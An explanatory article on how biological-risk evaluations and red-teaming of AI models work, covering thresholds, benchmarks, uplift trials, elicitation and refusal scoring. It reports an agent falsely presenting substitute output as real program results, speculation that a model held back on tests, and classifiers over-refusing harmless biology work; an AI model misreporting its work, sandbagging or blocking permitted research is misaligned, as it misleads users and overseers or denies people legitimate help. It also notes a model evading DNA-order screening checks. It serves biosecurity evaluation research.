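# What makes biological-risk evaluations and red-teaming of AI models effective

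## What is a biological-risk evaluation, and what is it meant to decide?

A biological-risk evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause harm with biology, and whether the protections around the model would prevent that. Most of the models tested are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions in ordinary language and increasingly carry out long tasks with software tools. Developers run most of these evaluations themselves before a release and report the results in a system card, the document they publish alongside a new model. Government institutes and independent organisations run others. All of them are supposed to help decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards.

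### Why biology is a hard case

Nobody has found a clean way to divide biological knowledge into a safe part and a dangerous part. Anthropic's post *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. To develop a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from work to isolate the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. The ability to help with research like this makes a model both useful and worrying. A vaccine researcher and someone with worse intentions might even type the same question.

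Much of this knowledge has been public for a long time, but misusing it also takes expertise, materials, equipment and money, and few people want to do so. Part of the expertise is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. A model that explains, plans and troubleshoots for anyone at any time might reduce the expertise needed. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes the worry that more people could become able to make a weapon, from lone individuals to state-backed groups. Steph Guerra, lead author of a report on the subject from the research organisation RAND, told Owens that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Supporting that claim requires defined thresholds and evidence that most of them have not been crossed.

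### The novice and the skilled team

A threat model explicitly describes who might cause harm, by what route, and which step the AI would make easier. Most of the work in this field is organised around two threat models. In one, a person with little training tries to make a weapon that already exists, and in the other, a capable and well-funded team tries to make something new. The novice lacks knowledge that any specialist has, while the team has that knowledge but lacks the judgement of a few people at the very top of the field. An AI model that explains standard laboratory technique could therefore help the novice a great deal and the team hardly at all.

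Anthropic has turned the two cases into capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability, set in advance, that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. The definitions stand in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the company's system cards label them CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological:

- A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to deploy them.
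- A model has CB-2 capabilities if it can take the place of the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. With the model, a well-resourced team could get from design to deployment without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

The footnotes to CB-2 make a vague idea much more definite. A well-resourced team is something like a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, and the small number of specialists is in the hundreds. The harm considered is at least comparable to that of COVID-19. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

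That last condition concerns uplift, the central quantity in the field. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone, so it depends on the alternative as much as on the model. If testers compared each new model only with its predecessor, small gains could add up to a large one without any single comparison looking alarming. A baseline fixed in 2023 guards against this.

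The two thresholds also differ in how much help they require. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it did not cross CB-2. These statements are compatible because a model can help a strong team significantly by saving it a lot of time, while the team may still need its world-leading specialist. In the system card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic listed the weaknesses that it believed kept the model below the threshold: few new ideas of its own, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration on technical matters, and mistakes that take real expertise to catch. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also has a two-step scheme, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts the biological tests by whether they bear on "High" or "Critical" capability.

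### Five kinds of test

Testers measure proxies for biological risk because they cannot run the direct experiment of waiting to see whether someone builds a weapon. Five kinds of proxy are in common use.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, scored the same way for every model. Testers use it to find out whether a model has the relevant knowledge. A prominent example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical virus research. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, so nearly every new model is released with results from several.

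In an agentic evaluation, the model uses tools to carry out a multi-step task instead of answering a question, so testers learn whether it can do the work and not only describe it. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) singles out one test from the card that measured how much of a wet-lab workflow the model could complete by itself. A wet lab is a laboratory where people do physical biological work. The test used a simulated lab and three harmless proxy organisms.

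An uplift trial compares people who have a model with a control group who do not, to measure how much the model helps. Some trials are done on paper and others in the lab, such as the one that the research organisation Active Site ran with novices. The control group makes these trials expensive, and exercises without one rely on estimates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes such an exercise from the system card of Anthropic's most recent model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports that people had produced with the earlier Opus 5.5. These figures are informative, but they are opinions about what would have happened without the model, which a trial would have observed directly.

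Red teaming is open-ended probing of a model for dangerous abilities or failures of safeguards. Red teaming by virologists or biodefence specialists shows what a knowledgeable person could get from the model that prepared questions would miss. Anthropic's experts developed catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insight that few experts in the world could provide).

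Finally, a safeguard test checks whether the protections stop dangerous requests and let harmless ones through. One layer of protection is model-level refusal, in which the model declines a request because of its training. The other is a system-level classifier, a separate program that reads the model's inputs and outputs and blocks hazardous exchanges. BioTIER, a test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, scores a model both on refusing hazardous biology queries and on answering benign ones.

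Readers can easily misread a result if they don't know which version of the model produced it. A model that refuses half the questions on a virology test will score badly even if it could answer them correctly. To measure ability, testers therefore prefer a variant made for testing that has no refusals or classifiers, called "safeguard-free", "helpful-only" or "railfree". Anthropic took several of its scores for Mythos 5.1 from an earlier helpful-only version for this reason. A high score from such a variant shows what the model could do without its protections, not what a member of the public can get from the product.

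The threat model should determine the choice of test. Anthropic treats its virology tasks as evidence about known weapons, its tests of designing and predicting biological sequences as evidence about novel weapons (CB-2), and expert red teaming as evidence about both. A high score on questions about routine laboratory problems would provide almost no evidence about CB-2.

### From a test result to a change in risk

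An evaluation makes people safer only if its result changes what someone believes about the model, that belief changes a decision, and the decision changes a safeguard or a release in a way that reduces risk. A scientifically excellent evaluation can still have no effect if one of these steps doesn't happen.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a recent case in which they did happen. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to several variants of the model on October 26, 2026. With the classifiers switched off, one variant refused only 2.1% of a set of hazardous requests, whereas earlier pre-release models, also tested without classifiers, had refused every request. SecureBio reported this on October 30. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every request in the set, and released the model publicly on November 17.

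The risk probably changed less than the jump from 2% to 100% suggests. The variants with full production safeguards had already blocked every one of these requests, so an ordinary user would have been refused with or without the repair. The repair strengthens a second layer of protection, which matters when someone has found a way around the classifier or OpenAI has switched it off for a trusted customer. The case is unusually well documented. It also involved a safeguard test, where the remedy follows almost directly from the finding.

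It is harder to base decisions on results about capability. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of hundreds of papers, whose main theme is the gap between the measurements and an estimate of real-world risk. Even what to believe about risk, given a result, is therefore uncertain. How that belief should lead to a decision can be just as unclear. A test informs a decision only if some possible result could have changed it. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complained that outsiders cannot tell what higher number would have counted as crossing it.

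Sometimes the decision an evaluation would inform has already been made. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the expanded safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5, even though it judged both models to be below CB-2. It also says it may skip costly work such as uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment of the risk. This is sensible up to a point, since an evaluation is most useful when its result could still change a decision.

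### Two errors and what they cost

An evaluation can go wrong by making a dangerous model look safe (a false all-clear) or a safe model look dangerous (a false alarm).

If an evaluation wrongly clears a model, the developer releases it with protections too weak for what it can do, and in the worst case somebody uses it to cause a catastrophe. How well the developer can correct the mistake depends on how it released the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add a classifier when it learns of the mistake. If it has published the model's weights, the files needed to run a copy, it cannot recall them.

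False alarms mostly harm people with legitimate work to do. The launch of Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general users, shows how much they can disrupt that work. Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the classifier and cut these diversions by about 85%, but said Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. False alarms also hinder biosecurity research. Turner tried to have AI agents check the facts in the review, but got refusals from nearly every model and went back to doing it by hand.

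Anthropic's tests had found that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, so on the company's evidence the model was not a false alarm. The "false positives" in the company's post are individual harmless requests that the classifier blocked. A false alarm in an evaluation would impose the same kind of burden on every biologist who uses the model, with no danger to justify it. It might also make people slower to believe the next warning.

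Developers lean towards caution because the worst outcome of a false all-clear is much worse than that of a false alarm. Anthropic concedes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, and treats the model as if it did. Vetted access eases the trade-off somewhat. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two names refer to one underlying model, which has strong biology safeguards for the public and looser ones for organisations that apply and pass a check. But caution does little harm only if the alarms are mostly right, so better tests help biologists too.

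### A short history

The first studies were small and informal. In 2023 Soice and colleagues reported a classroom exercise, with no control group, in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots about pandemic threats. Early in 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND compared teams that planned a hypothetical attack with and without a language model, and OpenAI ran a similar comparison with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Neither found a statistically significant effect. In 2025 evaluation results began to affect how models were released. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out the level of uplift its policy warned of, so it released the model under stricter safeguards. That July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* reported that the company was treating the new product as having High biological capability and had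 activated the corresponding safeguards. Active Site's laboratory trial, with 153 novices, followed in early 2026. By June the harder threshold, CB-2, was also in doubt, and Anthropic called its finding that Mythos 5 stayed below it "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Outside groups have since begun to check developers' conclusions. MCNAIR independently assessed the public evidence behind the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1, and SecureBio published its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra in December, two weeks after the model's release.

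## What can a benchmark score show?

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is worth examining closely because SecureBio took unusual care in making it and has run it on about three years' worth of models. SecureBio built it with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, to measure a kind of help that ordinary exams don't measure. When an experiment fails, a virologist will often show a colleague a picture of the cells and ask what went wrong, and the answer often depends on tacit knowledge. The VCT has 322 questions of roughly this sort.

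### Writing the questions and finding a baseline

SecureBio's 2025 account of the project, *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, describes how 68 virologists submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Contributors needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience and had nearly six on average. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, with both sides anonymous to each other. SecureBio also gave the questions to non-experts with web search and removed the ones they could answer. Of the 322 remaining questions, 221 include an image. The questions focus on methods that could be used for either ordinary research or misuse, and SecureBio left out a small amount of material it judged too hazardous.

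To get an expert baseline, SecureBio asked virologists to name the areas they knew best and gave each of them questions from those areas. The virologists could use the internet, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the leading model when SecureBio published the results in April 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the same questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, could already beat the median virologist, but no test results showed this until more than a year later.

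But 22.1% is a strangely low score for specialists working in their own specialties. This is partly because of how the test is scored and partly because of what counts as a right answer.

### All-or-nothing scoring

In the multiple-choice version of the VCT, more than one of the listed statements can be correct, and the test-taker gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones. If a question lists five statements, each either true or false, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible answers, so a random guesser would be right about 3% of the time. On an ordinary question with five options and one right answer, the guesser would be right 20% of the time. The virologists' score of 22.1% is therefore about seven times the chance level in this example, although it would be close to chance on an ordinary exam.

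This scoring also magnifies modest differences in knowledge. If someone judges each of five statements correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting all five right is p⁵. The virologists' score of 22.1% would then correspond to judging about 74% of individual statements correctly, and o3's 43.8% to about 85%. A score of 61%, almost three times the virologists', would correspond to about 91%. Real questions differ in length and difficulty, and errors on one question tend to go together, so these figures are only illustrative.

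The format may also suit models better than people. A model can consider every statement as thoroughly on the last question as on the first. A virologist who spots the main fault in an experiment but overlooks a minor one gets no credit, even though finding the main fault might have been enough in the lab.

Other results suggest that format and baseline matter a lot. OpenAI's 2025 *ChatGPT Agent* system card includes 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, listed as multiple choice, on which people averaged 40%. An easier format probably explains much of the gap between 40% and 22.1%, but the two sets of questions were not identical. All the models beat the human average, even the much older GPT-4o. For another test, OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory protocols and removed the options, so that test-takers had to write their own answers. No model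 reached 42% on that test, the median score of 19 PhD scientists. Whether models seem to have overtaken experts at troubleshooting therefore depends on which of the two results one reads.

The choice of expert baseline also matters. On OpenAI's multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, every model scored above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), but none reached the experts' consensus score (80%). The individual score seems more relevant if the worry is a novice who has no expert to ask. For a well-funded team with several specialists, the consensus score is the better comparison, since they could already pool their knowledge.

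### What counts as a right answer

The VCT's answer key records what a few virologists agreed was the right way to solve each problem. SecureBio concluded that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying this consensus, while the leading models are surprisingly good at it. Its explanation is that the models have absorbed the views of many specialists from papers, forums and patents, so their answers amount to a "wisdom of the crowd". Seth Donoughe, who directed SecureBio's AI group until July 2026, has since reported in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that scientists tend to overestimate both their own abilities and how far they agree with one another.

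If this is right, the virologists lost some marks because laboratories disagree, not because of ignorance. SecureBio also found a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the answer key. When experts are the only judges, it is hard to tell whether the models or the key are right. Nobody knows what a perfect virologist would score, but it may be less than 100%.

More importantly, the people who averaged 22.1% are working scientists who get experiments to work anyway, presumably by asking colleagues, trying again and noticing things at the bench. The VCT measures how well a model can fill in for the helpful colleague, but not how often the person who asked would then succeed.

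### Scores at the end of 2026

OpenAI's flagship models have improved steadily on the VCT since o3. In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, higher than the score of any human expert who had taken the test. The next flagship scored about 54% in mid-2026, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. By December, SecureBio was reporting about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra, counting only the questions that the model did not refuse.

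GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, an updated version that SecureBio designed to be more resistant to shortcuts, which are ways to find the right answer without the knowledge being tested, such as by picking up clues in the wording. If the model had relied heavily on shortcuts, its score should have dropped on the new version. The nearly equal scores are good evidence that it did not, provided the two versions are otherwise about equally hard.

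SecureBio's three other knowledge benchmarks moved in different directions:

| Benchmark | What it covers | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | practical work with high-concern human pathogens | modestly higher |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | standard methods that any molecular biology lab needs | lower |
| World-Class Biology (WCB) | rare knowledge held by a handful of specialists | lower |

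The model remained far above the median expert on all of them. SecureBio described the changes overall as mixed, with no distinct step up in biological capability.

### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

A low score on a test like the VCT can be good evidence that a model is safe, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it is dangerous. Practical troubleshooting is only one of many things that must go right to make a weapon. A model that cannot help with it is unlikely to get a novice through the whole process. If the model can help, the novice still faces other obstacles, from materials to hands-on skill, and the test measures none of these. SecureBio says the VCT "does not measure hazardousness per se", since biologists use all the techniques in it every day for beneficial research.

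Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous before testing it. Dangerous models score high 95% of the time, and safe models score high half the time. If the model scores low, the probability that it is dangerous falls from 20% to about 2%. If it scores high, the probability rises to only about 32%. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that a low-scoring model is safe, but needs to investigate a high-scoring one further.

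Now suppose that models in general have improved, so that safe ones, like dangerous ones, score high 95% of the time. A high score then leaves the probability at 20%, where it started, and the developer could have predicted the result without running the test. The benchmark is saturated as a way to rule out danger, which happens long before any model scores 100%. At 61%, the VCT still has plenty of room to rank models against each other. But every new flagship model can be expected to beat the experts, so developers can no longer expect the most reassuring result, a score well below the experts'.

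Rule-out still works for weaker models, at least in principle. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses the VCT, HPCT, MBCT and WCB, among other evidence, to support rating its model's effect on biological-weapons risk as "Limited". This kind of argument requires that the low scores reflect real inability, but formatting errors can also lower scores. The report describes some models copying a stray dollar sign from the answer template, which made the scoring software treat clear answers as missing. The ability tested also has to be one that the person in the threat model lacks. A low VCT score wouldn't show that a model is useless to a team of virologists, who can do their own troubleshooting and might want help with design.

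SecureBio has responded to the objection that a novice wouldn't know enough to ask VCT-style questions. It argues that tutorials and AI models can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems on which virologists think people are most likely to fail without experienced guidance. This is plausible, and it makes a high score more worrying than a high score on a trivia quiz. However, it is a claim about what beginners do, so testers need to check it with beginners.

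WCB is the most serious attempt at a benchmark hard enough to show that a model is dangerous. Ben Mueller of SecureBio, writing in the same post as Donoughe, explains that it is meant to detect when a model can stand in for a PhD scientist with rare, specialised expertise, which is close to the question behind CB-2. It has 96 questions with free-form answers, and experts score under 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%. When SecureBio's own scientists worked with a safeguard-free variant of Sol, they found that it gave experts meaningful uplift but still needed human input because of its limited judgement and perspective, so the high score did not mean that the model could stand in for such a scientist. Poor strategic judgement was also among Anthropic's reasons for placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Questions about judgement are difficult to write with answers that graders can check against a list, so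 a model can do extremely well on WCB while lacking the judgement that matters most for the threshold.

### What the trends are worth

Benchmarks can be worth running even if they don't settle whether a model is dangerous. Dozens of experts were needed to write the VCT, but it can be run on another model without them. SecureBio now publishes a dashboard that covers more than three years, nine companies and over a dozen measures, with every model run under identical configurations. No human trial could cover nearly as much. Bryce Cai of SecureBio presented an early version in December 2025 and pointed to scores rising across the board on biology benchmarks, including ones that other groups had made (Cai, in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*).

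Trends have also affected at least one important decision. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High biological capability, though it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It did so because earlier models had already been close to the threshold and this one was a little better. OpenAI believed that a series of improvements that each looked minor could together take a model over the threshold. Relying on the trend was sensible, because waiting for proof could have meant releasing a dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

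The reply is therefore partly right, but small changes in score are hard to interpret. SecureBio gave GPT-5.5's score of 52.0% a margin of 0.3 points either way. A margin that narrow can only describe how much the score varies when the same model retakes the same test, not how much it depends on which questions the test includes. If the 322 VCT questions are a sample of all the practical problems in virology, the margin on a 61% score could be as wide as five points either way. For a 68% score on the 96 questions in WCB, it could be nine. Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, because both face the same hard ones. Still, a gain of three points on the VCT doesn't show much about virology in general.

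The version of the model matters too. SecureBio's April report gives the pre-release GPT-5.5 a score of 53.2% on WCB, but its report on Sol gives Sol 68% and says this is about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies roughly 59% for GPT-5.5. The released model may have been better than the version tested in April, or the set-up may have changed. The difference of about six points is larger than many of the gaps between models that people discuss.

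A model with internet access may also find the answer to a published question instead of working it out. After OpenAI removed more of these cases from its written-answer protocol test, o3's score fell below the 43% OpenAI had originally reported. A realistic test of what the model can help with should still allow browsing, because an attacker could look things up too. But a trend in scores will exaggerate progress if it counts finding a published answer key as solving a new problem.

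A flat or falling score has more than one possible explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted that the model scored slightly lower on OpenAI's tests for High biological capability and slightly higher on those for Critical. Mowshowitz worried that the model might have recognised the tests and held back, but acknowledged that this came more from a general concern than from the scores themselves.

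The most defensible use of trends in benchmark scores is to decide where to investigate further. A sudden jump on a cheap benchmark is a good reason to run an expensive study. But the lack of a jump provides little reassurance about a model that already scored higher than the experts.

### When the model has to do the work

Agentic evaluations are somewhat closer to real-world use than question-and-answer tests, and can reveal weaknesses those tests would miss. In 2025 SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to use a specialised protein-design program. The agent failed to install it, wrote substitute scripts and falsely presented their output as results from the program. A user without expertise might have believed this claim. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on ABC-Bench, its set of computer-based molecular biology tasks, the model reasoned well about the biology but sometimes lost marks for trivial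 coding errors such as bad indentation.

These weaknesses have shrunk quickly. On ReproBAIT, a SecureBio test in which an agent must rebuild a published biological AI tool from the papers about it, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. The safeguard-free variant of GPT-6.2 Astra recovered between 77.9% and 106.6% depending on the task, so its version sometimes outperformed the original.

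Agentic tests can saturate as well. Frontier models now match or exceed the 24% that PhD biologists averaged on ABC-Bench, and in 2025 ChatGPT agent was already getting a perfect score on one design task in nearly every run. High scores on agentic tests are also ambiguous in the same way as those on other tests. The safeguard-free variant of Sol set a record on a test of evading the safety checks that companies run on DNA orders. The scoring program gave full credit to the approach it found, but SecureBio judged that the approach would be inconvenient for a malicious actor to carry out, so it might be of limited use in practice.

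The GPT-6.2 system card includes three newer tests, all exploratory, which Turner quotes. Two are meant to work without experts who know the answer. For one of these, Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. The model can't find the answers online, and they come from experiments instead of a panel. Donoughe favours this kind of test because experiments can still provide correct answers after models have surpassed every human expert. Twenty-one results are very few, though, so a model could score well by luck.

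In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. OpenAI scores each method's accuracy on data the model hasn't seen, and grades its novelty separately. This comes closer to the creativity that would matter for CB-2 than any multiple-choice test. But it works only where someone can check the result soon afterwards. Donoughe points out that the value of a new theory or research direction may take years to become clear, and these are the contributions for which a team would most want a world-leading specialist.

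The third is the simulated laboratory mentioned earlier, which Sequitur Research built. Its task would take several weeks in a real lab. The model got no human guidance once the run had started. It had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, handle samples, recover from its own mistakes and interpret the data. This covers far more of the work than the VCT, which presents one problem at a time and supplies the relevant facts. In the simulation, the model has to notice that something has gone wrong before it can fix it.

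But a simulation contains only the problems its designers thought of and knew how to model. Real experiments also fail for reasons that nobody identifies. Sequitur's version assumed an advanced and well-resourced facility, so a good result would be stronger evidence about a funded team than about a novice in a makeshift lab. OpenAI also said it had no threshold yet for concerning uplift. Without one, the test can show that the next model is better than this one, but not whether either is dangerous.

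Benchmarks can include some of the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces BioBasicsBench, in which agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. OpenAI argues that benchmarks built from the figures in scientific papers may miss this ambiguity, because scientists choose their clearest images for publication.

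None of these tests includes the person whom the threat model is about. A score can be too low because the model failed at a step that a human could easily do, or too high because a beginner would misunderstand the model's excellent advice. Donoughe argues that humans and AI increasingly do scientific work together, so measuring the model alone can mislead. Better questions and more realistic simulations won't fix this, because they still don't measure what people do with the model's help.

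## How hard must testers try to draw out what a model can do?

A test shows more reliably what a model can do than what it can't. A correct answer shows that the model can solve the problem, barring a lucky guess or a leaked answer. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked badly, withheld a tool it needed or stopped it too soon. Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. A failure is only weak evidence that the model lacks an ability if the testers made little of this effort.

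When testers don't try hard enough to draw out a dangerous capability, the developer tends to conclude wrongly that the model is safe. After release, a huge number of people use the model for months, and some will be more persistent or inventive than the testers. Testers also have less time; SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra less than three weeks after getting access.

### What testers can change

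Testers can raise a model's score without making the model itself more capable. They can choose a variant that doesn't refuse, give it better tools, allow it more time and computing power, let it try more than once, and ask the developer how to get the best results.

Tools can change which of two models looks stronger. In one of Anthropic's tests, models predict whether altered versions of a harmless virus's protein shell will assemble correctly. Anthropic ran the test in five set-ups, from reasoning alone to building a specialised prediction program from supplied data. Mythos 5.1 did better than every other model on reasoning alone, but slightly worse than Opus 5 with some of the data sets. A harness, the software that surrounds a model and manages its tools, can also affect how strong a model looks. SecureBio specifies that GPT-5.6 Sol scored its 54% on the VCT without Codex, OpenAI's coding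 harness, so the figure may understate what the model can do with Codex.

Even small changes in set-up affect scores. Anthropic recently updated its version of the VCT so that newer models could use their settings for longer reasoning. Under the old version, Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%, while under the new one they scored 55% and 59% respectively. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, which seems right.

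More time usually helps, though not always. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic had models plan a 24-hour protein-design project on their own, with a budget of $10,000 and a goal of 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 tried twice, at different effort settings. One run produced 17 unranked designs, and the other produced nothing and went silent for its last eight hours. Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few to say how often this happens, but a two-hour test would probably have missed it.

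A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This is 57% for eight attempts and 99% for 44. A tester who gives the model eight attempts could therefore report either the 10% average or the 57% chance of at least one success. The better figure depends on whether the user can recognise a success. Someone who asks for a computer program can run all eight versions and keep one that works. A novice with eight laboratory plans may be unable to tell which would work, and trying each one could take weeks.

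The developer's advice is valuable because its staff know which prompts and settings suit the model. OpenAI gave SecureBio suggestions for getting the most out of GPT-6.2 Astra, while SecureBio kept control of the method. Even with good advice, testers may not draw out everything a model can do. Anthropic considers getting the most scientific benefit from its models "a challenging and error-prone process", even for expert researchers who have used them a lot.

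It makes sense to measure a model's best performance first and then find out separately how much of it novices can obtain. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices working with language models often did worse than the models alone. When the threat model concerns a novice, a model's best performance therefore overstates what most beginners would get from it today. However, someone who works out a good way to use a model can write it down for others, and developers keep making their products easier to use. The gap also matters much less for a well-funded team, which can hire people who are good at getting results from models.

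### Which version to test

Because refusals lower scores, testers measure a model's ability on a version without safeguards, and use the production version to measure what the public can get. A developer needs both results to know how dangerous the model would be without safeguards and how well the safeguards reduce that danger.

The cleanest design tests one underlying model under several safeguard configurations, so any difference in results must come from the safeguards. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra this way. The four variants it charted scored between about 59% and 62% on the VCT, excluding refused questions, so the safeguards apparently made little difference to the quality of the answers the model did give.

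A safeguard-free variant can differ from the released model in more than its refusals. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 came from an earlier point in training and still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of hazardous or dual-use biology tasks. Participants in Anthropic's red teaming generally used this version, and Anthropic suspects the weaknesses they found were somewhat more pronounced in it than in the final model.

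Anthropic's case that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 rests on weaknesses that red teamers found in a version with its refusals removed. If removing the refusals also harmed the model's judgement, the red teamers were testing a less capable model than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic replies that similar weaknesses are easy to observe in the final Mythos 5.1, and says the problem modestly reduces its confidence. It also found that better prompts and harnesses fixed some failures, while the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". That is the right kind of evidence because it suggests a real limit on ability, but Anthropic doesn't say how much effort was made. Anthropic's case would be more convincing if the same experts had worked with both versions.

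For Opus 5, Anthropic tested several snapshots, including a helpful-only one, and reported the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's "capability ceiling". This errs towards caution, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a little too high. On one long virology task, Opus 5 scored 0.802, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable, and the average across snapshots might have been below 0.80. But the highest score is a ceiling only for the versions and set-ups that Anthropic tried. A larger budget might have raised all the scores.

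Some developers also test a worst-case version of a model before they publish its weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can modify the model.

### What a refusal does to a score

When no safeguard-free variant is available, testers must decide how to score refusals. Zhang and colleagues ran four models ten times each, without human help, on the Long-Form Virology tasks and scored every refusal as zero. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its benchmark scores and calls the result "refusal-corrected".

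The same answers can get very different scores under these methods. Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Model A refuses 40 questions and gets 36 of the other 60 right, while model B answers all 100 and gets 50 right.

| | Refusals count as zero | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 36 of 100 = 36% | 36 of 60 = 60% |
| Model B | 50 of 100 = 50% | 50 of 100 = 50% |

Model B looks more capable by the first method and model A by the second, although neither model has changed a single answer.

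Neither method shows how model A would have done on the 40 questions it refused. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share a of the rest right, its score if it had answered every question would be between (1 − r)a and (1 − r)a + r. For model A, that range is 36% to 76%. If it had refused only two questions, the range would be two points wide. A refusal-corrected score is therefore most trustworthy when the model refused few questions.

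Testers who leave refused questions out of a score are in effect assuming that the model would have done as well on those questions as on the others. There is no particular reason to expect this, because the model may refuse the questions that seem most hazardous, and those could be harder or easier than the rest. They are also the questions testers care about most. In an earlier assessment, SecureBio found that a pre-release model matched the leading models on a protein-design task after correction for refusals, but that its high refusal rate limited further analysis.

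Scoring a refusal as zero makes more sense when the question is how much help a user gets from the production version, since a refused request provides none. SecureBio warns that its corrected scores don't describe the help available under production safeguards. But a user can rephrase a refused request, so even a score that includes the zeros may underestimate what a persistent person could obtain. Zeros are misleading as a measure of ability. Zhang and colleagues list refusals among the limitations of their Long-Form Virology results because refusals make the unaided models look weaker than they are.

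Some replies don't fit either category. On one of SecureBio's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced the hazardous part of a request with something harmless and kept helping. SecureBio points out that the help might still be useful for the original purpose. Testers who score such replies need to publish the rule they used, since different rules could produce different refusal rates.

### The dispute over the sequence-design budget

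One objection concerns the budget for a test of Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic ran with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. The test-taker receives RNA sequences, each with a score from an undisclosed experiment, and has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno has given the test to 57 people since 2018, all from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic treats a strong result as a necessary but not sufficient early indicator of ability relevant to CB-2.

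The 57 people were told to spend no more than two to three hours on the task. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use, a processor suited to machine learning, and up to one million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It made eight attempts. Its average attempt beat the 75th-percentile person at design and the 90th-percentile person at prediction, and one attempt beat the best person at prediction. Anthropic's higher mark for notable capability requires the average attempt to beat the best person.

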